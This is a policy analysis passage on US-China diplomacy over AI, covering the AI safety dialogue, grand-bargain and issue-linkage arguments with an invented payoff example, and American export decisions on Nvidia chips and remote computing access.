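China's commerce and foreign ministries both have a claim to the AI dialogue. The foreign ministry led China's side in Geneva in 2024. But in September 2026, the commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, leads China's side of that mechanism.

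China's foreign ministry has kept its own channel to Washington. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu visited in July and met senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. He also met members of both chambers of Congress, so Beijing evidently knows that it has to deal with Congress as well as Trump. His ministry said afterwards that China was ready to carry out the presidents' understandings on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese Vice FM holds talks with US on building constructive bilateral relationship* (2026).

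As far as is known, Beijing has not named anyone to lead the exchange promised for November. He Lifeng's team could reach agreement quickly with Bessent, but it would be tempted to trade AI commitments for concessions on tariffs and soybeans. Diplomats would be more likely to steer the talks toward the United Nations. The agencies that supervise Chinese AI companies would have to carry out any promise about testing or incident reports, but they have led neither round of talks so far.

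### Dependence or computing power

Chinese policymakers are divided over American chips. Lizzi Lee, writing for DigiChina, calls the two camps "security hawks" and "development boosters". The hawks fear dependence on the United States and would accept its chips only temporarily, while China builds its own. The boosters want more computing power now, and China's leading AI companies agree because Chinese chips still can't adequately replace American ones for some of their work. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing delayed the purchases.

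Lutnick hopes that selling chips to China will make it dependent, which gives hawks in Beijing their best argument for refusing the chips. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says Nvidia's chips would also tie China more closely to supply chains running through Taiwan, which may be even harder for Beijing to accept.

The Fudan researchers are closer to the hawks. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip purchases in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing infrastructure on suppliers it considers unreliable. But they also call chips the easiest test to verify of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Beijing could therefore demand that Washington lift its controls and still buy few chips, so an American offer of more sales might be worth less than it appears.

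China's legislature can't realistically reject a deal that Xi wants, but the ministries can delay carrying it out. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a delay comes from officials' disagreements or from Xi himself. Triolo thinks both presidents will have to restrain hardliners at home for the improvement in relations to last.

### What Chinese experts propose

Around the time of the May summit, several Chinese scholars published ideas for the talks. These are not government policy, but they help to shape the debate in China, according to aisafetychina, which summarised them.

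Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic. She proposes narrow work on clearly shared risks, including technical exchanges on evaluating models, joint or parallel scenario exercises, and talks on terminology. She also suggested communication about AI incidents four months before the presidents agreed to set up a channel for it.

Sun Chenghao, her colleague, would build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. He wants to extend it to Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers, and to bring it into the United Nations. He also wants Washington and Beijing to work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so the two governments should agree on red lines. These methods and red lines could cover the warning systems that the 2024 statement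 leaves out. The United States would probably resist his United Nations plan, but the work between Washington and Beijing could go ahead without it.

Cai Cuihong insists on reciprocity. She wants both countries to share their methods for reporting incidents, evaluating models, red teaming and detecting deepfakes. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control, and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The American rule on remote access to chips, issued six months later, is the kind of restriction she opposes.

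In a broader essay, the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cites Mythos as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. CICIR proposes fewer practical steps than the university scholars. Its essay is useful mainly as a sign that concern about loss of control extends beyond the academics who regularly meet Americans.

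### Where the two sides overlap

Neither government has published its full negotiating position, so the "could accept" row of the table is based on what officials have already agreed to or proposed. The row also includes Sun's idea, which is an expert's suggestion.

| | United States | China | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants most | To stay ahead in AI and keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Access to technology without dependence on it, and an equal say in global rules | **Partly.** Both have reason to fear misuse by non-state actors, but their main aims conflict |
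| Could accept | Exchanges on testing, incident warnings, and a human role in major military decisions | Exchanges on risks, incident warnings and human control of AI; perhaps nuclear red lines, as Sun proposes | **Yes.** This is the most promising ground for a deal |
| Refuses | Global governance of AI, costly safety rules, and, in Bessent's view, sales of the most advanced chips | Rules that Washington writes alone, and chip sales on terms it considers unfair | **No.** They disagree about chips and the United Nations, though both reject a slowdown |

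## Could AI safety be part of a wider bargain?

On AI alone, Washington and Beijing can probably agree to compare testing methods and warn each other of accidents, but not much more. A wider bargain might take them further, because a government could accept a safety commitment it disliked in return for something it wanted on tariffs, minerals, investment or security. The most ambitious version, a "grand bargain", would settle most of the big disputes between the two countries in one deal.

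### The case for a grand bargain

Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar, makes the fullest case for a wider bargain in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (2025). He compares the present to 1972, when Richard Nixon went to China. He argues that Biden saw the contest with China as one between democracy and authoritarianism, but that Trump has no such ideological objection and often praises Xi.

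Trump is also less bound by what his party has said about China. Nixon's long record as an anti-communist made it hard for critics to call him soft, and Trump is similarly protected because he started the trade war. Tangen (2026) adds in *The Emergence of a 'Grand Bargain'* that a settlement would let Trump claim that years of tariffs and threats had been part of a plan for peace.

A president can also trade concessions across issues in ways his officials can't, because an official who makes a concession on chips gets no credit for a gain on soybeans. By May 2026, Trump had held back new export controls and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would irritate Xi, according to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026).

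Wu would begin with economics. China would buy more American goods, and the United States would loosen its export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off the Entity List. Beijing would relax its limits on rare earths in return for looser American limits on technology. Wu expects the resulting trust to support harder talks about security. He mentions AI only briefly, as one of four subjects for "strategic dialogues", along with nuclear weapons, space and cyber threats.

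The two governments have since set up an AI dialogue without a grand bargain. A bargain would matter more for commitments that require concessions, such as limits with inspections.

Bessent said on 23 September that he had met He Lifeng to see if they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to The Korea Times' *US, China agree to extend trade truce by two months* (2026). Beijing had raised the idea three days earlier, during the 12 hours of talks that produced the plan for an AI incident channel. Bessent did not say what the deal would cover, and he was equally willing to continue the truce.

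Many specialists doubt that a grand bargain is possible. Brookings' *Trump, Xi, and the false hope of a grand bargain* argues that the two countries' central demands conflict, since Beijing wants the US to acquiesce over Taiwan and Washington wants China to renounce force there. It recommends separate agreements on each issue, with penalties for violations. Singer calls a grand bargain that ends much of the competition over AI "neither realistic nor desirable". Before the Beijing summit, Legarda and Gunter's *Xi seeks to buy time as he meets Trump in Beijing* (2026) predicted a marginal deal or none, which was roughly right. Even Tangen was less hopeful by September, when he said the two-month extension of the truce "isn't a bridge to a grand bargain", according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*.

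These objections are weaker against a smaller package. Washington could exchange one tariff cut for one safety measure without settling the future of Taiwan.

### The Boards of Trade and Investment

Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote for DigiChina that the two boards Trump and Xi created in May 2026 could stop either side from arbitrarily breaking the truce, even if they don't build trust. Regular meetings also give officials a chance to raise complaints before their leaders respond with tariffs.

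The boards started slowly. Harding predicted in early September that they would not be fully operational before Xi's visit. The White House then announced that the two leaders had put them into operation, but the Board of Trade first met only six days before the Shenzhen summit. Trump said at the summit that the board had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*), though one meeting could hardly have done that.

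Neither board seems designed to handle AI. The Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", according to the White House. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China expects the Board of Investment to help decide which technologies count as sensitive, but he considers AI obviously sensitive. Bessent is to chair the Board of Investment and also leads the AI talks, so he could connect the two. He has said the board would keep non-sensitive Chinese investments from going to CFIUS, the US committee that can block foreign purchases on security grounds. Beijing would value that, so Washington could offer it in exchange for safety commitments.

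### Why negotiators link issues

A country that is strong on one issue can use that strength to win concessions on another. China does this when it holds back rare earths to resist American tariffs. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) thought most well-known cases of linkage were of this kind. But they argued that countries can also link issues because both will gain, as in ordinary trade, where each gives up something it values less than what it receives.

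Nixon made such a bargain with Japan in 1969. He agreed to return Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately promised to limit Japanese textile exports. Linking the two issues helped the leaders agree, but it did not give Sato control over the people who had to carry out his promise. Japan's textile industry resisted, and he could not keep it. The two governments quarrelled until 1971, when Japan accepted limits under the threat of American quotas.

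Adding an issue can also make agreement harder. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that a new issue can create room for a deal or destroy the room that already exists. It also makes the negotiation more complex, sometimes in unforeseen ways.

### A made-up example

Suppose the United States wants China to adopt a safety measure, such as independent testing of its most capable models before release, and China wants a cut in American tariffs. The numbers in this example are invented, and a positive number means a government is better off.

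| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure alone | +2 | −1 |
| Tariff cut alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

China would refuse the safety measure without the tariff cut, and the United States would refuse to cut tariffs without getting the safety measure in return. Both governments gain from the package.

However, China gains even more, 3 instead of 2, if it takes the tariff cut and skips the safety measure, and the United States then loses 1. If *p* is the probability that China complies, the United States' expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The package therefore benefits the United States on average only if *p* is more than one half.

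Now suppose the American concession lowers the US payoff by 1.5 and Washington can't take it back. The United States gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if China complies and loses 1.5 if China cheats. If the probability of compliance is *p*, the expected gain is 0.5*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.5, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 75%.

China also has to judge how reliable the US is. If it adopts the safety measure and Washington keeps the tariffs, China loses 1, so it should agree only if it thinks the chance of an American tariff cut is better than one in three. It may struggle to be that confident. *Can Washington still strike a grand bargain with Beijing?*, a reply to Wu in Pearls and Irritations, argues that, after events in Venezuela and the Middle East, Beijing can't be sure what sort of country it would be bargaining with.

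### Paying in steps

Washington could reduce its risk by cutting tariffs in stages. Suppose it divides the original tariff cut into four equal parts, asks for a quarter of the safety measure after each one, and stops if China skips its share. The United States would then lose 0.25 instead of 1 if China cheated at the first step, and would still gain 1 if China completed all four. Assuming that China would cheat at the first step if it cheated at all, the United States would now gain on average if the chance of compliance were above 20%. China would also have more reason to comply, because it would gain only 0.75 by cheating at the first step, compared with 2 by completing all four.

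With the larger concession, the same four steps reduce the required probability from 75% to about 43%, even if Washington can't take back what it has already given up. If it can, the required probability is even lower.

If the deal has a fixed number of steps, China could complete the first three parts of the safety measure, take the last tariff cut and then skip the last part. Washington can avoid this by having no final tariff cut. It would instead suspend a tariff for a few months at a time and renew the suspension only while China complied.

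The two governments already use temporary concessions in trade. On 9 November China postponed an additional 24% tariff on American goods until 10 January without abolishing it (Yicai Global, *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*, 2026). It also extended its pause on rare-earth export curbs for the same two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Advanced chips would be a worse concession because the seller can't recall them after delivery.

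Instalments help only if Washington can tell whether China is complying. Customs officers can count soybeans, but Washington might not know whether a Chinese laboratory had tested a model properly. In that case, it would keep delivering instalments and could still lose the full amount.

### The Phase One agreement

In his first term, Trump tried a written bargain with exact figures. In the Phase One trade agreement, signed in January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate, for a total of $502.4 billion. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the total, according to a calculation by Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, cited in The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022). Two years at the 2017 rate would have come to about $302 billion,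 so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement* reported that the pandemic and the trade war itself both hurt sales. According to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*, Bown found that American exports to China would probably have been 19% higher without the trade war and the agreement. China may therefore have broken its promise partly because the target was unrealistic, but it was never on track to meet that target.

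Washington had conceded fairly little in advance. It cut one set of tariffs from 15% to 7.5%, cancelled others it had planned and kept most of the rest. It could have raised tariffs again when China bought less than it had agreed to, but neither Trump nor Biden did so for that reason. The threat of withdrawing a concession deters cheating only if the other side expects it to be carried out.

Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, told Semafor that China "didn't honor" the Phase One trade deal. He was right that China fell short on its promised purchases, but Lobosco reports in *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* that both leaders stopped escalating tariffs after the signing. The tariff truce was easier to keep because each government could see a new tariff at once and answer it with its own.

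The Phase One trade deal is a discouraging precedent for a package that offers concessions elsewhere in return for large AI commitments. China missed its purchase targets even though anyone with trade data could calculate the shortfall, and safety work inside a company is much harder to measure. Phase One is more encouraging about mutual restraint, provided each side can quickly see when the other breaks its promise.

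### Fentanyl

The closest precedent for trading tariff relief for cooperation on safety is the deal on fentanyl. Beijing suspended cooperation against illegal drugs in August 2022 to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It agreed to resume in November 2023, when Washington took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List. Trump imposed new tariffs over fentanyl in 2025, then halved them at Busan in return for Chinese promises to control the chemicals used to make it.

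China has since acted on some of its promises. According to the White House list that Tulsa Today reprinted, it introduced export controls on two of these chemicals and brought the orphines, another class of deadly drugs, under legal control. In August 2026 it arrested 21 of its citizens, using information from American law enforcement.

The White House was advertising its own success, and arrests do not prove that less fentanyl reached the United States. The tariff can't fully explain the arrests either. Fair Observer's *The Illusion of the Grand Bargain* (2026) recounts that six months earlier, the US Supreme Court had struck down tariffs based on the emergency law Trump used. Still, the White House could point to specific Chinese actions, which it can't yet do for AI safety.

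### The record of the truce

China has kept its trade promises unevenly since Busan. Bessent said that by September 2026 China was meeting its requirement to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on the $17 billion a year of other farm goods that Washington said China had promised in May. American officials also complained of slow rare-earth deliveries. Harding cites a July report that the sale of 200 Boeing aircraft was "falling apart" because Beijing feared the United States might later restrict support for the planes.

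McCarthy and Liu (2026) report in *From a ‘board of trade’ to Boeing planes* that Beijing had not directly confirmed the $17 billion or the Boeing order after the May summit. They calculate that the promised farm purchases, including soybeans, would be worth about $27 billion a year, compared with American farm exports to China of $24.4 billion in 2024. Even if China complied fully, the purchases would mostly restore trade lost in the tariff war.

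Despite these shortfalls, the two governments extended the truce for two months. Greer said Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. The short extension gives both governments an early chance to withdraw their concessions. Wu, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would come back to ask for more.

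The truce has therefore worked best as a promise not to escalate. It shows that two governments can tolerate a partly broken bargain when the alternative is worse for both, but not that China would accept burdensome AI rules in return for lower tariffs.

### Safety talks are easy to suspend

If AI safety became part of a trade deal, a quarrel over tariffs could end the safety work too. During a dispute over Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks, counter-drug cooperation and several military talks, though none of these had caused the dispute. Goods trade between the two countries still reached a record that year. Suspending the talks let Beijing show its anger with little harm to China, while cutting trade would have hurt both countries.

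Linkage can also damage the trade side of a deal. As Carraro and Marchiori (2004) explain in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, linking two issues may lead more countries to cooperate on one but fewer on the other. For example, if Washington demanded inspections of AI companies before renewing the truce, Beijing might refuse to renew it.

Supporters of linkage can reply that keeping safety separate doesn't protect it either. Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan, even though no bargain linked the two. A tariff suspension that depended on safety talks would give China something to lose by leaving them. This is a good reply, but it applies only if a concession actually depends on the talks. The AI dialogue shares summits and negotiators with trade, but no published text makes a tariff cut depend on it.

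### Taiwan as part of the price

A bargain that covers security could also include Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", according to Harding. In September 2026 a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. Wu wants Washington to call on Taiwan to stand down and to use US influence to prevent any open move toward independence. In return, under Wu's proposal, China would make a good-faith effort to curtail military activity around the island.

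Feifei Hung of the Asia Society warned in DigiChina that Taiwan's future increasingly depends on negotiations in which it takes no part. Using arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip would also be hard to reconcile with the Reagan administration's 1982 assurance to Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales.

Neither government is known to have offered concessions on Taiwan in exchange for AI safety commitments, and Harding notes that other American officials say policy toward the island hasn't changed. The United States also depends on Taiwan for advanced chips. Aidan Powers-Riggs argues in DigiChina that Trump can't reduce support for Taiwan without endangering American ambitions in AI, which may protect the island better than any official assurance.

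Sebenius's warning applies here, because adding Taiwan could destroy an otherwise possible agreement. Members of Congress who would accept an exchange of testing methods could turn against it if the deal also included concessions on arms for Taiwan. Such concessions would also be hard to reverse. Washington could release a delayed arms shipment later, but Taiwan would have gone without the weapons in the meantime. Xi, meanwhile, could not be sure that the next American president would honour the deal.

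Washington can reduce this danger by saying what it will not trade. Harding wants Trump to declare that decisions about Taiwan will depend on the island's security needs and American law, not on bargaining with Beijing.

### Promises kept for show

A country that receives a tariff cut for testing its AI models has a reason to test only enough to keep the cut. It could, for instance, require companies to publish safety reports but let them release models whatever the reports found. Brookings cites Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarise islands in the South China Sea as an earlier promise of this kind that Beijing broke.

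But AI may be easier to supervise than trade. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries, most with ties to the state. It argues that tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American firms in China because the firms' commercial links were too entrenched, while AI's institutions are still young enough to shape. With so few laboratories, officials could check each one, though a government with close ties to its laboratories could help them hide a problem.

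Negotiators could also offer concessions only for work that the other side can check. For example, American and Chinese teams could test the same open-weight model and compare their results. Each team could rerun the other's tests without entering a foreign laboratory or seeing a secret model. These tests would not reveal what either country's most advanced systems can do, so they would justify only a small concession, such as a short tariff suspension on a few goods.

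## Are AI chips being traded for other things, and should they be traded for safety?

A "chip deal" with China can mean several exchanges. In a chips-for-trade deal, Washington loosens its export controls in return for minerals, purchases or lower tariffs from Beijing. In a chips-for-revenue deal, the US government lets an American company sell to China in return for a share of the revenue, so Beijing doesn't have to concede anything. In a chips-for-safety deal, Beijing would commit to making Chinese AI safer in return for chips. Trump has made deals for trade and revenue since 2025, but none of the agreements he and Xi have published exchanges chips for safety.

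### The H20

The United States first imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later to stop companies such as Nvidia from designing chips that fell just below the limits, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia then made a weaker chip for China, the H20, that complied with the new rules. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later, according to Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

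That reversal is the clearest case of chips being exchanged for trade concessions. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had made the H20 part of its deal with China over rare-earth magnets. China had restricted exports of these magnets in April, during the tariff war. Each government lifted a restriction it had recently imposed, so neither gained much that it had lacked at the start of the year.

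In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. China was not a party to the agreement, and its regulators were by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

### Blackwell

Trump proposed to discuss the B30A, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H20, with Xi at Busan. White House officials and members of Congress criticised the idea, and it did not become part of the deal, according to the German Marshall Fund. China made no concessions in exchange for Blackwell chips because the US did not sell it any.

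Trump is still open to the idea. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Waiting would reduce the risk to the American lead, but Beijing would offer less in return.

### The H200 and its licence terms

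In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip from its Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Under American export rules, a chip's score is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, and the H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

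The Commerce Department published the formal rule on 15 January 2026. Under it, officials judge each licence application separately instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity that goes to US customers or reduce the production capacity available to those customers, and a third party must test the chips in the United States. Chinese buyers must also certify that they won't put the chips to military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

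The Next Web calls the 25% that the US government takes a revenue share, but Financial Express describes it as a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, which enter the United States and incur the tariff before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips are routed through the United States.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, so a 25% charge on all of them would have raised about $600 million. The charge doesn't reduce the harm the chips could do if misused, and it gives Washington a financial reason to approve more sales.

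It is much less clear what Beijing gave for the H200 than what it gave for the H20. The H200 decision followed trade negotiations, but that doesn't mean it was made in return for something China did in those talks. Chinese companies may have had more say than their government. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on 2 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early in the year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their position on to US officials, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't known whether the department adopted any of the companies' changes.

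### Why so few H200s reached China

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

Few of the H200s that Washington approved reached China. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.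 Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Even if all ten companies cleared in May had received that many, the total would have been about a ninth of the number Washington approved.

The obstacle was Beijing's permission rather than demand. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on two unnamed people. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the latest quarter. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not counted most of the chips as sales in that quarter.

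The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Chinese chips fall furthest short in training, so this policy would let companies import chips where they most need them while they keep buying from Chinese manufacturers. It would also give both the security hawks and the advocates of development in Beijing part of what they want.

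On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left further sales out of its forecast. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

### The tightening of 16 November

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on machines in other countries. This was legal because the chips never entered China. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that credible estimates suggest such rentals supply a fifth of the AI computing power Chinese technology companies use, and could supply a third next year. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan.

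The rule that the Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting targets these rentals. It is the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give China-based companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone there might divert them.

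The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing had imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, so reinstating it would have been a natural response to the new rule.

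The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Xi may have to decide how to respond before he sees how the rule is enforced. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the minerals suspension on 27 January, but data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

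Washington also sent mixed signals. In the week after the summit it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, as Bessent had wanted. But according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), Trump also helped Huang, a leading opponent of strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, after Huang had resigned amid allegations about his private life. Nvidia evidently still has influence on the White House.

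| Date | American decision | What China did in return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Eased exports of rare-earth magnets, on Lutnick's account |
| August 2025 | Agreed to take 15% of the revenue from such sales | Nothing, because Nvidia and AMD pay |
| October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule; offered no Blackwell chips | Suspended its October rare-earth controls |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales under conditions, with a 25% tariff | Unclear; the decision followed trade talks |
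| May 2026 | Cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s | No visible easing on rare earths, whose exports stayed about 50% below their earlier level |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips | Threatened countermeasures, but kept its minerals ban suspended |

When China did give something in return, it held back a restriction of its own. Paul Triolo told DigiChina that at Busan each government had pledged not to take steps the other would see as a major escalation, especially on chips and minerals. He thought the May summit should have reaffirmed that pledge and apparently hadn't. So each government has mostly offered restraint in exchange for the other's. Neither has publicly defined a major escalation, so Washington can call the November rule a logical extension of existing controls while Beijing calls it a breach.

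### Has bargaining reduced AI to chips?

After the Beijing summit, Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, a branch of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argued that trade in chips had gone ahead while the presidents put off the important questions of how companies should build, test and export frontier models. They expected the world's rules to emerge by default as a result. The H200 licences, they wrote, had turned American export policy into "a sales mechanism rather than a denial regime". They added that India, the Gulf states and others that had aligned their AI plans with Washington, believing China would stay short of American chips, might now ask what they had gained from their concessions.

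This was a fair description of what the two governments had on paper in May. The chip licences named buyers and set a maximum quantity, while the AI talks had no date or agenda. But ORF Middle East overstated the progress on chips when it described trade as "resolved". The Next Web noted at the time that no H200s had reached the cleared buyers, and that chips and rare earths "did not move together in Beijing".

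Since then, progress on safety has not depended on progress on chips. The two governments set up the AI dialogue and agreed on the incident channel in September, when Beijing was still letting in only small numbers of H200s and export controls were, by Greer's account, off the agenda. According to CNA, neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's readout mentioned chips, although the November rule was only three days old. The readout did include Xi's appeal for cooperation on AI safety. That AI diplomacy continued after the rule suggests it had not become only a trade in chips.

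The criticism is stronger as a complaint about priorities. The Commerce Department can say to within a few chips how much computing power a Chinese company may rent without a licence, but neither government has defined an AI incident. Chip controls have four years of rules, licensing officers and court-tested law behind them, while the safety talks have almost none of that. Chip decisions also affect safety directly, because computing power helps determine who can build the most dangerous models. Officials have been making those decisions mainly with trade, revenue and the American lead in mind.

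### The case for trading chips for safety

The best argument for trading chips for safety is that Washington has been approving the sales anyway, and if it will license H200s for a 25% tariff, it could ask for safety measures too. The Commerce Department could do this without a treaty. Buyers already have to accept conditions on military use, and the department could also require any company training a frontier model on licensed chips to test it for dangerous abilities before release and report serious accidents. Companies short of computing power would have a strong reason to agree, and Xi would only have to let them.

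Supporters could also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons, which had to agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Almost every country eventually joined. The promise of technology made a one-sided treaty easier to accept, though many countries also joined because they didn't want a nuclear arms race with their neighbours.

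The nuclear comparison also shows why chips are awkward to trade for safety. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer cheats. American nuclear cooperation agreements also let Washington demand back the material it supplied if the buyer tests a bomb. But a chip keeps working for years without the seller's help. Safety commitments are also harder to check, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no comparable way to measure whether a company has looked hard for its model's faults.

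Renting out computing power would avoid part of this problem. A data centre can cut off a tenant in a day, and Miller notes that some analysts saw the rentals as a possible source of leverage if China came to depend on them. The November rule could make this easier because it requires large Chinese tenants to use a data centre with an American licence. Washington could grant these licences for six months at a time and renew them only while the tenant kept up its safety tests. A company that cheated would then get at most six months of computing power, though the United States still couldn't take back a model trained in that time.

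China's security hawks would object that Washington could end the arrangement whenever it likes, which makes it safe for Americans but risky for Beijing.

### Objections to the exchange

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks bargaining would undermine the safety work. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that the safety of advanced AI is a complex, changing problem, and that progress takes "a genuine and sustained desire to tackle the issues", not a "half-hearted concession" to another country. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls from the talks.

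His argument is convincing for research and testing. Finding ways a model might deceive its operators takes imagination, and a team that works only to earn a shipment of chips can run the standard tests, find nothing and stop. The argument is less convincing for simple tasks. A government can answer a hotline or publish a list of tested models without much enthusiasm, and people will still benefit. But China has accepted these tasks without being given any chips, so Washington would have little reason to offer chips for them.

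Singer also opposes the exchange, and his evidence suggests that Washington may not need to offer chips to get more serious safety work from China. He reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his own company's. One laboratory doesn't represent a whole industry, but this one shows that some Chinese researchers do such work for their own reasons. Offering chips could even reduce safety, because Beijing would have a motive to hold back measures it might otherwise have taken so that it could trade them for chips.

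MacCarthy and Schonander warn against a deal in which China gets more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-source models. Nearly all Chinese models are open source, and China relies on this to spread them at home and abroad. Beijing would see the demand as a way to hold back its companies in the name of safety. Washington would also be demanding restrictions that it doesn't place on American open models, which the Trump administration encourages. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same principle to their own side, saying that Americans shouldn't use safety talks to limit what Chinese AI can do.

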